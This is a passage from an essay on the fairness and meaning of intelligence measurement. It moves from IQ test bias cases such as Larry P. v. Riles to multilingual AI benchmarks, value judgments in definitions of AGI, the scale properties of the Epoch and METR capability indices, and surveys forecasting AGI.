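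Patricia Greenfield argued in 1997 that ability tests assume shared conventions about questions and answers, so translating a test's words is not enough. She had found that unschooled Wolof children in Senegal could not respond when she asked why they *thought* one glass held more water than another, but answered easily when she asked why it held more.

Bias against groups within one country is harder to demonstrate. Jensen limited his claim of unbiased tests to native-born minorities who speak English, and wrote in 1987 that a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences had reached the same main conclusions. Intuition is also unreliable for identifying unfair questions. Critics often cited a children's IQ test question about what to do if a much smaller child starts a fight, arguing that families teach different answers. Frank Miele compared children's results in 1979 and found this question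 relatively easier for Black children than for White children.

Checks for differential item functioning would miss a disadvantage that affects the whole test. Finding a general factor would not reveal it either, because if unfamiliar questions lowered everyone's score in one country by 15 points, the correlations within that country would not change. Warne and Burningham found a general factor in nearly all their samples from 31 non-Western countries, which suggests that abilities correlate in much the same way there, but is not evidence that a score of 90 means the same in any two countries.

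### Unequal prediction

Jensen's own definition of bias concerns prediction. Suppose a college uses test scores to predict students' grades:

predicted grade = a + b × score

The test is unbiased in this sense if a, b and the typical size of the errors are the same for every group. Otherwise, two students with the same score would have different expected grades, and a single formula would be wrong for at least one of them.

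The best data come from 176 American colleges, analysed by Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce in *Differential Prediction Generalization in College Admissions Testing* (2016). Among students with the same SAT scores and high school grades, Black students' college grades averaged 0.19 points lower than White students' on a scale from 0 to 4, and Hispanic students' averaged 0.10 points lower. Women's grades averaged 0.15 points higher than men's. A formula that ignored group membership would therefore predict grades that are slightly too high for Black and Hispanic students and slightly too low for women.

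Colleges varied widely around these averages. At many, the prediction was off by as much as a quarter of a grade point, in either direction. Some of this variation remained after Aguinis and colleagues allowed for chance and for differences between the student populations, so a test can predict fairly at one college but not at another.

Employment studies mostly find that cognitive tests do not underpredict minority workers' job performance. Berry and Zhao (2015), in *Addressing Criticisms of Existing Predictive Bias Research*, concluded that the tests still overpredict African Americans' performance. Results for Hispanic workers depend more on the method. A 2020 analysis found that tests underpredicted their performance by 0.21 standard deviations. *Challenging Conclusions About Predictive Bias Against Hispanic Test Takers in Personnel Selection* (2021) took all its figures from the same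 119 studies, rather than combining averages from different ones, and found overprediction of 0.04 to 0.20. There are also exceptions for Black workers. *Underprediction of performance for US minorities using cognitive ability measures* studied 972 employees of a clothing manufacturer and found that a common cut-off score would underestimate Black applicants.

Overprediction may sound like an advantage for the lower-scoring group, but a test made up entirely of fair questions would produce some of it. Any single score includes some luck, so the best estimate of a person's true score lies between the observed score and the group's average:

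estimated true score = r × observed score + (1 − r) × group average

Suppose a test's reliability is .9 and two groups average 100 and 90. For people who score 95, the estimated true score is 95.5 in the first group and 94.5 in the second. Members of the second group will therefore do slightly worse later on than members of the first group with the same observed score, even if nobody has treated them unfairly.

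A test can also meet the prediction standard and still be unfair. If supervisors underrate the same workers whom the test underrates, its scores will predict the supervisors' ratings well. Jensen's evidence is strong on the question he asked, whether scores predict the recorded outcomes, but it cannot show that those outcomes are fair.

### Larry P. and the use of test scores

In 1971 Black parents in San Francisco sued over their children's placement in classes for the "educable mentally retarded", then the official term. Black children made up 10% of California's students but about 25% of those classes. Peckham (1979) ruled for the children in *Larry P. v. Riles* and banned the use of IQ tests to place Black children in these classes.

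Judge Robert Peckham found that the tests were racially and culturally biased and that nobody had validated them for what he described as placing children more or less permanently in dead-end, isolated and stigmatising classes. Under the federal laws he applied, unequal outcomes required the state to justify its tests but did not by themselves prove bias.

A year later, in the Illinois case *PASE v. Hannon*, Judge John Grady reached the opposite conclusion about the same kinds of test. He read the questions one at a time, judged nine biased or suspect, and allowed schools to keep using the tests alongside other evidence. Neither judge's method was very reliable. Grady relied on intuition about individual questions, which Miele's result shows can be wrong, and the other judge relied on unequal placement in special classes, which could have causes other than the test.

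The later history of the California ban shows that withholding a test can also seem unfair. An appeals panel upheld the ban by two votes to one (Foster, 1984, *Court Finds I.Q. Tests Racially Biased for Black Pupils’ Placement*). In 1986 Peckham extended it to Black children referred for any kind of special education. A group of Black parents who wanted IQ tests for their children challenged the extension (Education Week, 1994). Peckham withdrew it in 1992, and an appeals court upheld that decision in 1994. The 1979 ban is still in force, although *Special Education Assessment of African American Students* (Calomese, 2022) notes that the original category of special class no longer exists and that the court has never decided what counts as its equivalent.

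The psychologist Asa Hilliard saw the accuracy of the tests as a secondary problem. In *Conflicting Ideas on the Banning of Intelligence Tests* (1987), he wrote that there was no evidence the tests benefited children, and recalled Peckham's deep concerns about the teaching in special education. Even a perfectly accurate placement test doesn't help children if they learn very little in the class where it places them.

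### Benchmarks written in English

A model has no education to lose, so a biased test cannot harm it as California's placements harmed children. The people who use the model are a different matter:

| Charge | For AI models | For the people who use them |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal averages | No unfairness to the model | A model may work worse in some languages |
| Questions that favour one culture | A possible error in the score | The score may overstate how well the model serves other cultures |
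| Unequal prediction | The same score may mean less for some families of model | The same score may predict good service for some users and poor service for others |
| Harmful use | No harm to the model | Buyers and developers may neglect people the tests leave out |

The test battery in *A Definition of AGI* illustrates the charge of cultural bias. English capitalisation, punctuation, usage and spelling are worth three of its 100 points. US history is one of four history subjects, but a model needs top marks in only two subjects to get both history points, so it could fail US history and still get full marks. Culture is worth another two points. The sample questions ask who the American president is, whether the US economy has been in recession and which word comes next in the song "White Christmas". Hendrycks and colleagues label these examples US-centric. They also acknowledge that their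 examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral, and they suggest adapting the tests to other languages and cultures.

At most five points depend directly on knowledge of English usage, popular culture or current affairs. The language of the other questions probably matters more. GPT-5 received full marks for reading, writing and mathematics on tests in English, but a model that reads and writes excellent English may do much worse in Yoruba. The published total of 57% is therefore a score for GPT-5 in English.

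The effect of language is easy to measure on the MMLU exam. In 2025 OpenAI reported GPT-5's scores on versions that human translators had prepared in 14 languages. The model answered about 91% of the questions correctly in Spanish, 88% in Swahili and 81% in Yoruba. At these rates, someone asking in Yoruba would get about twice as many wrong answers as someone asking in Spanish.

Harder questions can reveal larger gaps between languages. MMLU-ProX, also from 2025, tested 36 models on the same 11,829 questions in each of 29 languages, and found differences of up to 24.3% between languages with a lot of written material and those with little. Newer models have probably narrowed these gaps. Even good translations may not be equivalent tests, because translating a question can make it easier or harder for models.

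Translation also leaves a test's subject matter unchanged, so a question about American law is still about American law in Swahili. For *Global MMLU* (2024), Shivalika Singh and colleagues had people review 2,850 MMLU questions and found that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that required geographical knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe. Models also ranked differently on the culturally specific questions than on the others.

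The INCLUDE benchmark collects questions from local exams in 44 languages instead of translating American ones, so it is a better test of whether a model knows what students in Greece or Indonesia have to know. But its questions differ from one language to the next, so a lower score in Greek could mean either that the model is worse at Greek or that the Greek exams are harder. Evaluators need both kinds of test, because translated questions are better for comparing languages and local ones are better for finding out whether a model is useful in a particular place.

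Jensen's standard of equal prediction, under which a score should predict the same result for every group, is also useful for judging AI benchmarks. Suppose a telephone company buys a model that scores 90% on an English benchmark. The model resolves 85% of customers' problems in English but only 65% in Swahili. The same score predicts different results in the two languages, just as one SAT score can predict different grades for different groups. The benchmark may be valid for English speakers, and the company can discover the problem only by recording results separately for each language.

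Misusing benchmarks can also have lasting effects. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) compares benchmarks with school tests that become self-fulfilling. If a school gives fewer resources to children with low scores, those children may do worse on the next test, which seems to confirm the first. Similarly, if researchers invest in the kinds of model that do well on popular benchmarks, those models improve and their rivals fall further behind. The paper points out that nobody knows how well other approaches would do with as much money and software as neural networks have had. Some languages could fall behind in the same way, because developers have little incentive to improve a model in a language that no popular benchmark includes.

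### Whether every definition of AGI contains values

Including American pop songs in a test of general intelligence implies that they are worth knowing about. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that such judgments are unavoidable, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues extend the argument to AGI. In outline, it runs:

1. "Intelligent" both describes and praises. Philosophers call words like this thick concepts.
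2. Anyone who measures a thick concept has to decide what it includes, and that decision depends partly on which abilities are worth having.
3. A definition of AGI has to say what counts as intelligence in a machine, and also suggests what kind of machine is worth building.
4. Every definition of AGI therefore contains value judgments.

The first premise is hard to dispute as a claim about ordinary language. "Healthy" works the same way, since it describes the condition of a body and implies that the condition is good. A scientist could avoid the problem by giving "intelligence" a technical meaning. Warne and Burningham propose this for people. They want researchers to study the general factor, g, because statistical observation determines its boundaries, regardless of what each culture means by intelligence.

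Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that g covers only the most general level of ability, so researchers still need to decide which broad and narrow abilities to study. Researchers also have to choose the tests used to calculate g. For people, this choice has little effect, because varied test batteries give nearly the same general factor. Psychologists who disagree about which mental tests matter would therefore rank people in nearly the same order. However, these batteries consist of conventional mental tests, which don't measure how well someone raises children or manages a household budget. The neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield considers these better examples of general intelligence than winning at chess.

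The second premise matters more in practice for machines, because their abilities are less even. GPT-5's total falls if memory gets more weight and rises if mathematics does. Anyone who chooses the weights therefore has to justify them, and the justification will depend on what they want the machine to do.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find many value judgments in existing definitions of AGI. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. The models of the time were unreliable at arithmetic and facts, so the claim implies that these abilities are less important. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million within a few months, which makes earning money the measure of ability. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, complain that definitions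 of AGI mainly suit the economic interests of those trying to build it. They cite a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit.

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, so a machine that turned the world into paperclips would count as extremely intelligent. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that intelligence could also include working out which goals are worth pursuing. By that definition, a machine that questioned a foolish order might be more intelligent than one that carried it out efficiently. Most definitions also call for testing one system on its own, although people solve many of their hardest problems in groups. A definition based on collective intelligence might encourage developers to build tools that help groups rather than machines that replace individuals.

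"Levels of AGI" tries to avoid taking sides by offering a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues respond that the best language for one of these purposes may not be the best for another. A scale for tracking commercial progress might leave out a skill like deception, which a scale for assessing risk would have to include.

A sceptic could accept this argument but find it rather trivial, because every measurement involves a choice of purpose. Measuring a bridge's maximum load, for example, reflects the belief that bridges shouldn't collapse. The argument also moves quickly from practical purposes to ethical and political values, which are not always the same. Two companies could disagree about whether a model needs long-term memory only because they sell different products.

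Test results can be factual even when the definition of AGI behind them reflects value judgments. Once Hendrycks and colleagues have decided that an AGI should remember a story for two days, whether a particular model can do so is a question of fact, and people with opposite values should get the same answer. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li also want to preserve a limited form of neutrality in science. Their argument is most useful as a reason to state a definition's purpose and check how much the result changes under other reasonable choices, but it gives no reason to distrust a score as a measure of the specific ability tested.

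The language benchmark SuperGLUE averages eight tasks into one score for progress towards general understanding of English. Researchers at Stanford published another benchmark, HELM, in 2022. They chose tasks to represent socially important uses of language models, explained their choices and listed what was missing. HELM also measures properties other than accuracy, such as toxicity. HELM's choices are no more neutral than SuperGLUE's, but they are easier to criticise and revise.

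### The charge of eugenic origins

Other critics object more to the history of measuring intelligence than to the choices in today's definitions. Peckham recounted part of that history in his Larry P. opinion. In 1905 Alfred Binet developed the first usable intelligence test to find Parisian schoolchildren who needed help, and he protested against the idea that it measured something fixed. Lewis Terman of Stanford, who published an American version in 1916, thought that it did. He claimed that low intelligence was very common among Mexican and Black families and seemed to be inherited, and he hoped that testing would lead to "curtailing the reproduction of feeble-mindedness". This was eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children.

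Stephen Cave's "The Problem with Intelligence" (2020) connects this history to AI. Cave argues that people have long used claims of superior intelligence to justify ruling over others, including through slavery, colonialism and the exclusion of women from public life. On that view, a more intelligent machine naturally looks like a future master. Cave suggests that these associations still influence which machines people hope for and which they fear.

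Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres go further in "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024). They argue that the pursuit of AGI continues the eugenic project of creating superior beings and, like eugenics, benefits a powerful few and harms marginalised people. The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, that they say have inspired and funded much of the work on AGI. They trace these movements to the eugenics of the early twentieth century. For example, the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society.

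The historical link between eugenics and IQ testing is well documented. It extends directly to one of the AGI papers. "Sparks of AGI" took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement that also discussed average differences in IQ between racial groups. The link from eugenics to AGI research in general is looser. Many researchers have never belonged to any of the seven movements, and people within those movements disagree about whether anyone should build AGI at all. Building a capable machine is also a different aim from controlling who has children, which is the aim that made eugenics so harmful.

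Even if a measure descended directly from the work of eugenicists, that would not show that it is inaccurate. Francis Galton, who invented the word "eugenics", also developed correlation and regression, and his follower Karl Pearson gave correlation its modern formula. Researchers now use the same methods to detect discrimination, and Shalizi used them to criticise g. The evidence on whether a test predicts an outcome does not depend on its inventor's opinions. In any case, several definitions of AGI, including the one in OpenAI's charter, owe little or nothing to IQ tests.

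History can still justify asking for more evidence. Terman's confident claims about race did not follow from his test scores, and similar mistakes are easy to repeat when people treat a score as a measure of overall worth. Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on history, which is that engineers can test a system properly only if it has a defined purpose, and a system meant to do everything has none.

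Anyone who defends a test by saying that it predicts outcomes also needs evidence that it does. In *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?*, Richardson and Norgate (2015) questioned the correlation of about .5 between IQ and job performance that psychologists regularly cited, and later estimates are much lower. HumRRO's *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance?* reports that structured interviews, rather than cognitive tests, may be the best predictor, based on a reanalysis by Paul Sackett.

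A test's success at prediction supports using it only for purposes that someone has checked. IQ scores predict how well children do at school, but in the Larry P. case, Judge Peckham found no proof that they were valid for placing children in separate classes permanently.

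## Whether capability scores have equal units

Claims about the pace of AI progress depend on how large differences in ability are, which even a valid and fair test may not show. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Growth in capability sped up by that much only if a point represents the same amount of capability at the top of the index as lower down.

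### Order, intervals and ratios

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measurements by the comparisons they allow. An ordinal scale only ranks things. On an interval scale, equal differences in number stand for equal differences in the thing measured. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so it makes sense to call one thing twice as large as another.

Celsius is an interval scale. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as a rise from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero is only the freezing point of water. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are about 283 and 293.

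| Scale | Everyday example | What it could show about AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Finishing places in a race | The new model is better than the old one |
| Interval | Degrees Celsius | This year's improvement was larger than last year's |
| Ratio | Length in metres | The new model is twice as capable as the old one |

The percentage of questions a model answers correctly is a ratio scale for counting correct answers, but usually only an ordinal scale for ability. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka Vaintrob gives the example of FrontierMath, which has 300 problems. A jump of 20 percentage points could come from a broad improvement in mathematics or from one new skill that lets the model solve 60 similar problems.

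### Michell's objection

The psychologist Joel Michell has argued since the 1990s that psychologists assume mental abilities are quantities without testing the assumption. One person can be better at reasoning than another even if there are no units of reasoning, just as one novel can be funnier than another. Michell considers whether an ability has equal units to be a question of fact that assigning numbers does not answer.

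The equal spacing of IQ scores is a convention, though it can easily be mistaken for a discovery. The publisher of a test assigns scores of 100, 115 and 130 to the 50th, 84th and 98th percentiles, and the two 15-point gaps are equal only because the publisher chose to spread the scores along a bell curve. If the publisher had reported percentiles instead, the gaps would be 34 and 14 points, and people's ranking would be the same.

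In August 2026 Gregory Lewis, a contractor with the research organisation Forethought, applied this objection to AI in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. Lewis describes IQ points as equal by stipulation, but accepts that averages and correlations of IQ scores usually still give sensible results, because most statistical methods work reasonably well even if the scale is somewhat stretched. A stretched scale is a problem for claims that depend on the size of a gap, such as any claim that progress is speeding up.

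### The defence from item response theory

Item response theory offers a better argument for equal units than the bell curve does. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

As in process overlap theory, θ is ability and b is difficulty. A unit of ability has the same meaning everywhere on the scale, because one extra unit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7 on every question. For example, it raises a 50% chance to 73%, and a 73% chance to 88%. Chess ratings use nearly the same equation, so a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% against them, whether both are beginners or both are grandmasters.

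Conjoint measurement, which Duncan Luce and John Tukey published in 1964, provides a way to test for such units. Anyone can check that length is a quantity by laying two rods end to end, but nobody can lay two people's reasoning end to end. Luce and Tukey's method needs only comparisons of order. Suppose that:

- Ann is at least as likely to get a medium question right as Bob is to get an easy one right.
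- Bob is at least as likely to get a hard question right as Cal is to get the medium one right.

Suppose Ann is at least as likely to get a medium question right as Bob is to get an easy one right, and Bob is at least as likely to get a hard question right as Cal is to get the medium one right. If ability and difficulty combine by simple addition, Ann's lead over Bob is at least as big as the gap between easy and medium, and Bob's lead over Cal is at least as big as the gap between medium and hard. Ann must therefore be at least as likely to get the hard question right as Cal is to get the easy one right. Researchers can check whether she is. If the answers pass every check of this kind and meet some technical conditions, ability has an interval scale. Michell regards this as the right sort of test and complains that psychologists rarely carry it out.

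Michell doubts the Rasch model because its units come from the randomness in people's answers. If everyone always passed the questions below their level and failed those above it, the answers would put people in order but would not show how far apart they were. A perfectly precise test would therefore have no equal units. Lewis suggests a possible reply, that a question people sometimes get right gives more information than one with a strict threshold. This reply works only if the randomness is part of the ability itself and not just error.

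Even if a test passes a check for equal units, those units measure success at answering questions. Suppose one student gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4. Their odds of a correct answer are 3 to 2 and 2 to 3, so the first student's odds are 2.25 times the second's. That does not make the first student 2.25 times as good at mathematics. The distinction between success and ability hardly matters in chess, because being good at chess is more or less the same as beating people at it.

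### How Epoch AI calculates its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which relies on the correlations between benchmarks, applies a similar equation to AI models and whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains the method, which used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations:

1. The researchers remove any model with scores on fewer than four benchmarks, because there is too little to compare it with.
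2. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)). C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, which determines how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ is the logistic curve from the Rasch model, which turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%.
3. A computer adjusts every C, D and α together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Models that took different benchmarks can share a scale because other models took both.
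4. The researchers choose a zero and a unit by giving WinoGrande, an old common-sense benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.
5. For the published index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

The fourth and fifth steps are arbitrary, so ratios between scores are meaningless. GPT-5 scores 35% to 46% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the original scale, depending on the version of Claude, but only 15% higher on the published one. Rescaling preserves the relative size of gaps between scores, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit preserves the relative size of gaps between temperatures. Epoch AI therefore calls the scale linear and says that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150.

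That depends on the curve in the second step. Suppose three models score 27%, 50% and 88% on a benchmark. To find the gaps in capability between them, we have to run the curve backwards. With a slope of 1, the logistic curve gives:

C − D = ln(score / (1 − score))

The three models are therefore at −0.99, 0 and 1.99, so the upper gap is twice the lower one. The complementary log-log curve is also S-shaped, but it approaches 100% more abruptly than it rises from 0%. It gives C − D = ln(−ln(1 − score)), which puts the models at −1.16, −0.37 and 0.75. A third option is a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%.

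| Curve | Gap from 27% to 50% | Gap from 50% to 88% | Upper gap divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.0 |
| Straight line | 0.23 | 0.38 | 1.7 |
| Complementary log-log | 0.79 | 1.12 | 1.4 |

Each curve has its own units, so only the last column can be compared across curves. The models rank in the same order on all three curves, but how much larger the second improvement was than the first depends on the curve.

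More benchmarks can help decide between the curves. Suppose the same models take a harder benchmark with the same slope, and the middle model scores 27%. The logistic curve predicts 12% and 73% for the other two, while the complementary log-log curve predicts 13% and 62%. Real scores are too noisy for such a clean test. When the researchers compared the logistic curve with the straight line, the two explained 86.4% and 86.8% of the variance respectively, so the data gave no good reason to prefer either.

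### Lewis's case against the index

Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem. The index correlates at about .97 with a simple ranking of the models, so reasonable curves would all produce a similar trend over several years. The choice could matter more when comparing two recent releases.

A more serious problem is that the index assumes the same curve for every benchmark, apart from differences in difficulty and slope. Whether a benchmark consists of chess puzzles, science questions or coding tasks, a rise from 50% to 73% on it has to represent the same gain as a rise from 73% to 88%. There is no obvious reason why it should. If each benchmark can have a curve of its own shape, we can stretch one end of the capability scale, adjust the curves to compensate and fit the scores exactly as well as before, so only the order of the models is certain.

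Lewis also worries that the benchmarks depend on the models. Designers want tests that distinguish between current models and the next few, so they choose tasks that those models can nearly do. Psychologists had a similar problem when they combined tests for different school years into one scale. Children appeared to improve faster or more slowly as they got older, depending on the method used to combine the tests.

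The index provides a possible example. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the best models' scores rose by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. The usual explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time. Lewis calculated that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, and suggested that the index may have come to give more weight to the skills in which the new models were strongest.

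This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak, as Lewis admits. The formula already gives each benchmark its own slope, so steeper slopes don't automatically create a false acceleration. The evidence for a real acceleration is not very strong either. When the researchers tested their method on simulated data with steady progress, it wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time. They also recalculated the overall rate of progress 100 times, leaving out some benchmarks at random. The rate usually stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, so it does not depend on a few unusual benchmarks, but this check can't detect a bias that most of the benchmarks share.

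Lewis thinks some scales are better than others. Capability is surely closer to the index than to the index raised to the power of 250, and people can often tell that one gap is much larger than another. But even these judgments can conflict with the index. On the index, the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 is about 0.6 units and the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is about 1.0, yet many people were more impressed by the first jump. The researchers suggest that people noticed the second jump less because it came in smaller steps, or that the early scores are unreliable because there are so few of them. Lewis's simpler explanation is that the statistical model determines the sizes of the gaps, so there was no reason to expect them to match how impressive the AI models seem.

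### The straight line and the exponential curve

METR's best-known measure looks very different. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a set success rate, usually 50%. METR has people complete software tasks, records how long they take, and then sees which tasks a model can do. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), by Alexander Barry, gives the formula:

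P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. This is almost the same equation as Epoch AI's, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. The main difference is that METR determines the difficulty by timing people or, for some tasks, estimating the time, whereas Epoch AI infers it from the scores.

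The index has risen in a nearly straight line since 2023, apart from the change in 2024, while the time horizon has grown exponentially. Both can describe the same progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that this equation converts one into the other fairly well:

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

Adding a fixed amount to C multiplies the time horizon by a fixed amount. At the average rise of 0.55 units a year, the horizon becomes 7.6 times as long each year, doubling about every four months. When Epoch AI launched the published index, a doubling corresponded to roughly 5 points. A rise from 130 to 150 therefore appears as four equal steps on a chart of the index, but as an increase of about 16-fold on a chart of the time horizon. The data cannot determine which chart's scale measures capability in equal units.

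### Whether time is a better unit

Time has the advantage of being measured in equal units with a true zero, and Vaintrob lists time horizons among the few AI measures with fairly natural units. But equal differences in time horizon do not necessarily correspond to equal differences in capability.

Lewis points out an odd result of treating minutes of time horizon as equal units. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. The 426-minute gain from this one update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Counting doublings gives a more believable answer. The update added 1.3 doublings, compared with more than 12 from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5, assuming a plausible horizon of three seconds for GPT-2.

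Lewis suggests that the exponential curve may have more to do with people than with AI. The time a person needs rises very steeply as a task gets harder. A mathematics student might take an hour to answer an exam question that someone else would need weeks of study to answer, but few people would call the student hundreds of times better at mathematics. If human time grows exponentially with difficulty, a model that improves at a steady rate will have an exponentially growing time horizon.

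Even doublings of the time a task takes humans may not be equal steps in difficulty for a machine. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for the AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's difficulty scale also relies on item response theory, but this result probably does not depend much on the choice of curve, because any reasonable curve will give 3-minute and 30-minute tasks similar difficulties if models succeed on them about equally often.

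The formula can also give a model a shorter time horizon when its record is strictly better. Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, and its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The perfect scores on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time is more sensitive to the choice of tasks. When METR expanded its set of tasks in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, according to *METR have released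 Time Horizons 1.1*.

An hour in one kind of work is also not equivalent to an hour in another. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa reports that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. An hour has no fixed economic value either. Kwa warns that doubling the time horizon does not double the amount of work AI can automate, partly because more capable models tend to fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to fix.

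These problems have persisted as models have improved. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, but that models still do worse than people on work that requires judgment.

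### What Epoch AI and METR accept

Neither organisation appears to have published a formal reply to Lewis. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI and Barry and Tom Cunningham of METR commented on drafts, though Lewis notes that this does not mean they agree. Both organisations already concede part of the argument in their documents. Epoch AI says other things people care about may not be linear in its index. But it still treats a change in the slope as a sign of faster or slower progress, which is the claim Lewis disputes.

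Kwa defends the long-run trend in time horizons, not the exact figure for any model. METR's tasks range from seconds to many hours, so moderate errors in timing them hardly affect the overall rate of growth. This is a good defence of the doubling time as a measure of growth in task length, but it does not show that each doubling adds the same amount of capability. Kwa also accepts that an AGI might have an infinite time horizon, in which case no finite horizon would be halfway to AGI.

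For machines, a unit of capability could be the improvement from ten times as much training compute, with everything else about the training unchanged. In three families of Meta's Llama models, that improvement ranged from 0.28 to 0.46 units on Epoch AI's original scale, so the conversion is still very uncertain. The new unit would also be partly a convention, because each tenfold increase may not make a model better by the same amount.

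Temperature measurement once had a similar problem, because mercury and alcohol expand at slightly different rates and thermometers made with them disagreed. Scientists needed a better theory of heat to decide which scale was right, and nobody has a comparable theory of capability. Until someone does, Lewis prefers specific measures such as the number of security incidents, unemployment or what customers will pay for a better model. Money does have equal units, but a price measures what an upgrade is worth to a buyer, not how much more capable the model is.

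## Which objections weaken forecasts of AGI

Unequal units are a problem for some forecasts and irrelevant to others. A forecaster may give a date for AGI, give a date for a particular test result, or extend a trend, and each of these relies on different assumptions:

| Forecast | Example | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Date for AGI | "AGI by 2047" | Forecasters mean the same thing by AGI and would agree that it had arrived |
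| Date for a test result | "90% on a certain exam by 2027" | Someone will run the test under the stated conditions |
| Extended trend | "Time horizons will keep doubling every four months" | The trend will continue, and the measure will keep its relation to whatever the forecaster cares about |

### How wording changes the date

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers about when machines would outperform people, different respondents answered different questions, whose wording AI Impacts has published. Some were asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their median answer was 2047. Others were asked when, for any occupation, machines "could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply, and their median answer was 2116.

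An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Respondents' forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than their date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) suggests that full automation also requires economic deployment. Respondents may have read the question that way, although it was only about what people could build. Even within one definition, the answers shifted by 10 to 15 years when the organisers framed the question differently.

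AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* advises against quoting medians alone. Combining the answers to both wordings of the survey question gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range conveys the uncertainty much better than either median, 2047 or 2116.

The 2023 survey predates reasoning models, so its dates are now mainly of historical interest. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports answers from April and May 2026 and defines AGI much more precisely. The system must be commercially available, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would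 agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction.

The 2050 date is easy to misquote because it leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. If we treat the medians as one person's forecast, the chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%, and it reaches 50% only in about 2057. A footnote in the post also describes AGI as beating the *top* human performance, a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

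The forecast date of AGI depends on whether the definition requires machines to master "most" occupations or "every" occupation, because machines will not master them all at once. Suppose there are 100 occupations, and the dates at which machines master them follow a bell curve with an average of 2035 and a standard deviation of five years. Machines would then master half of the occupations by 2035, 90% by about 2041 and the last one in about 2047. Three forecasters who agreed on this curve could still give dates for AGI up to 12 years apart if one required half of the occupations, another 90% and the third all of them.

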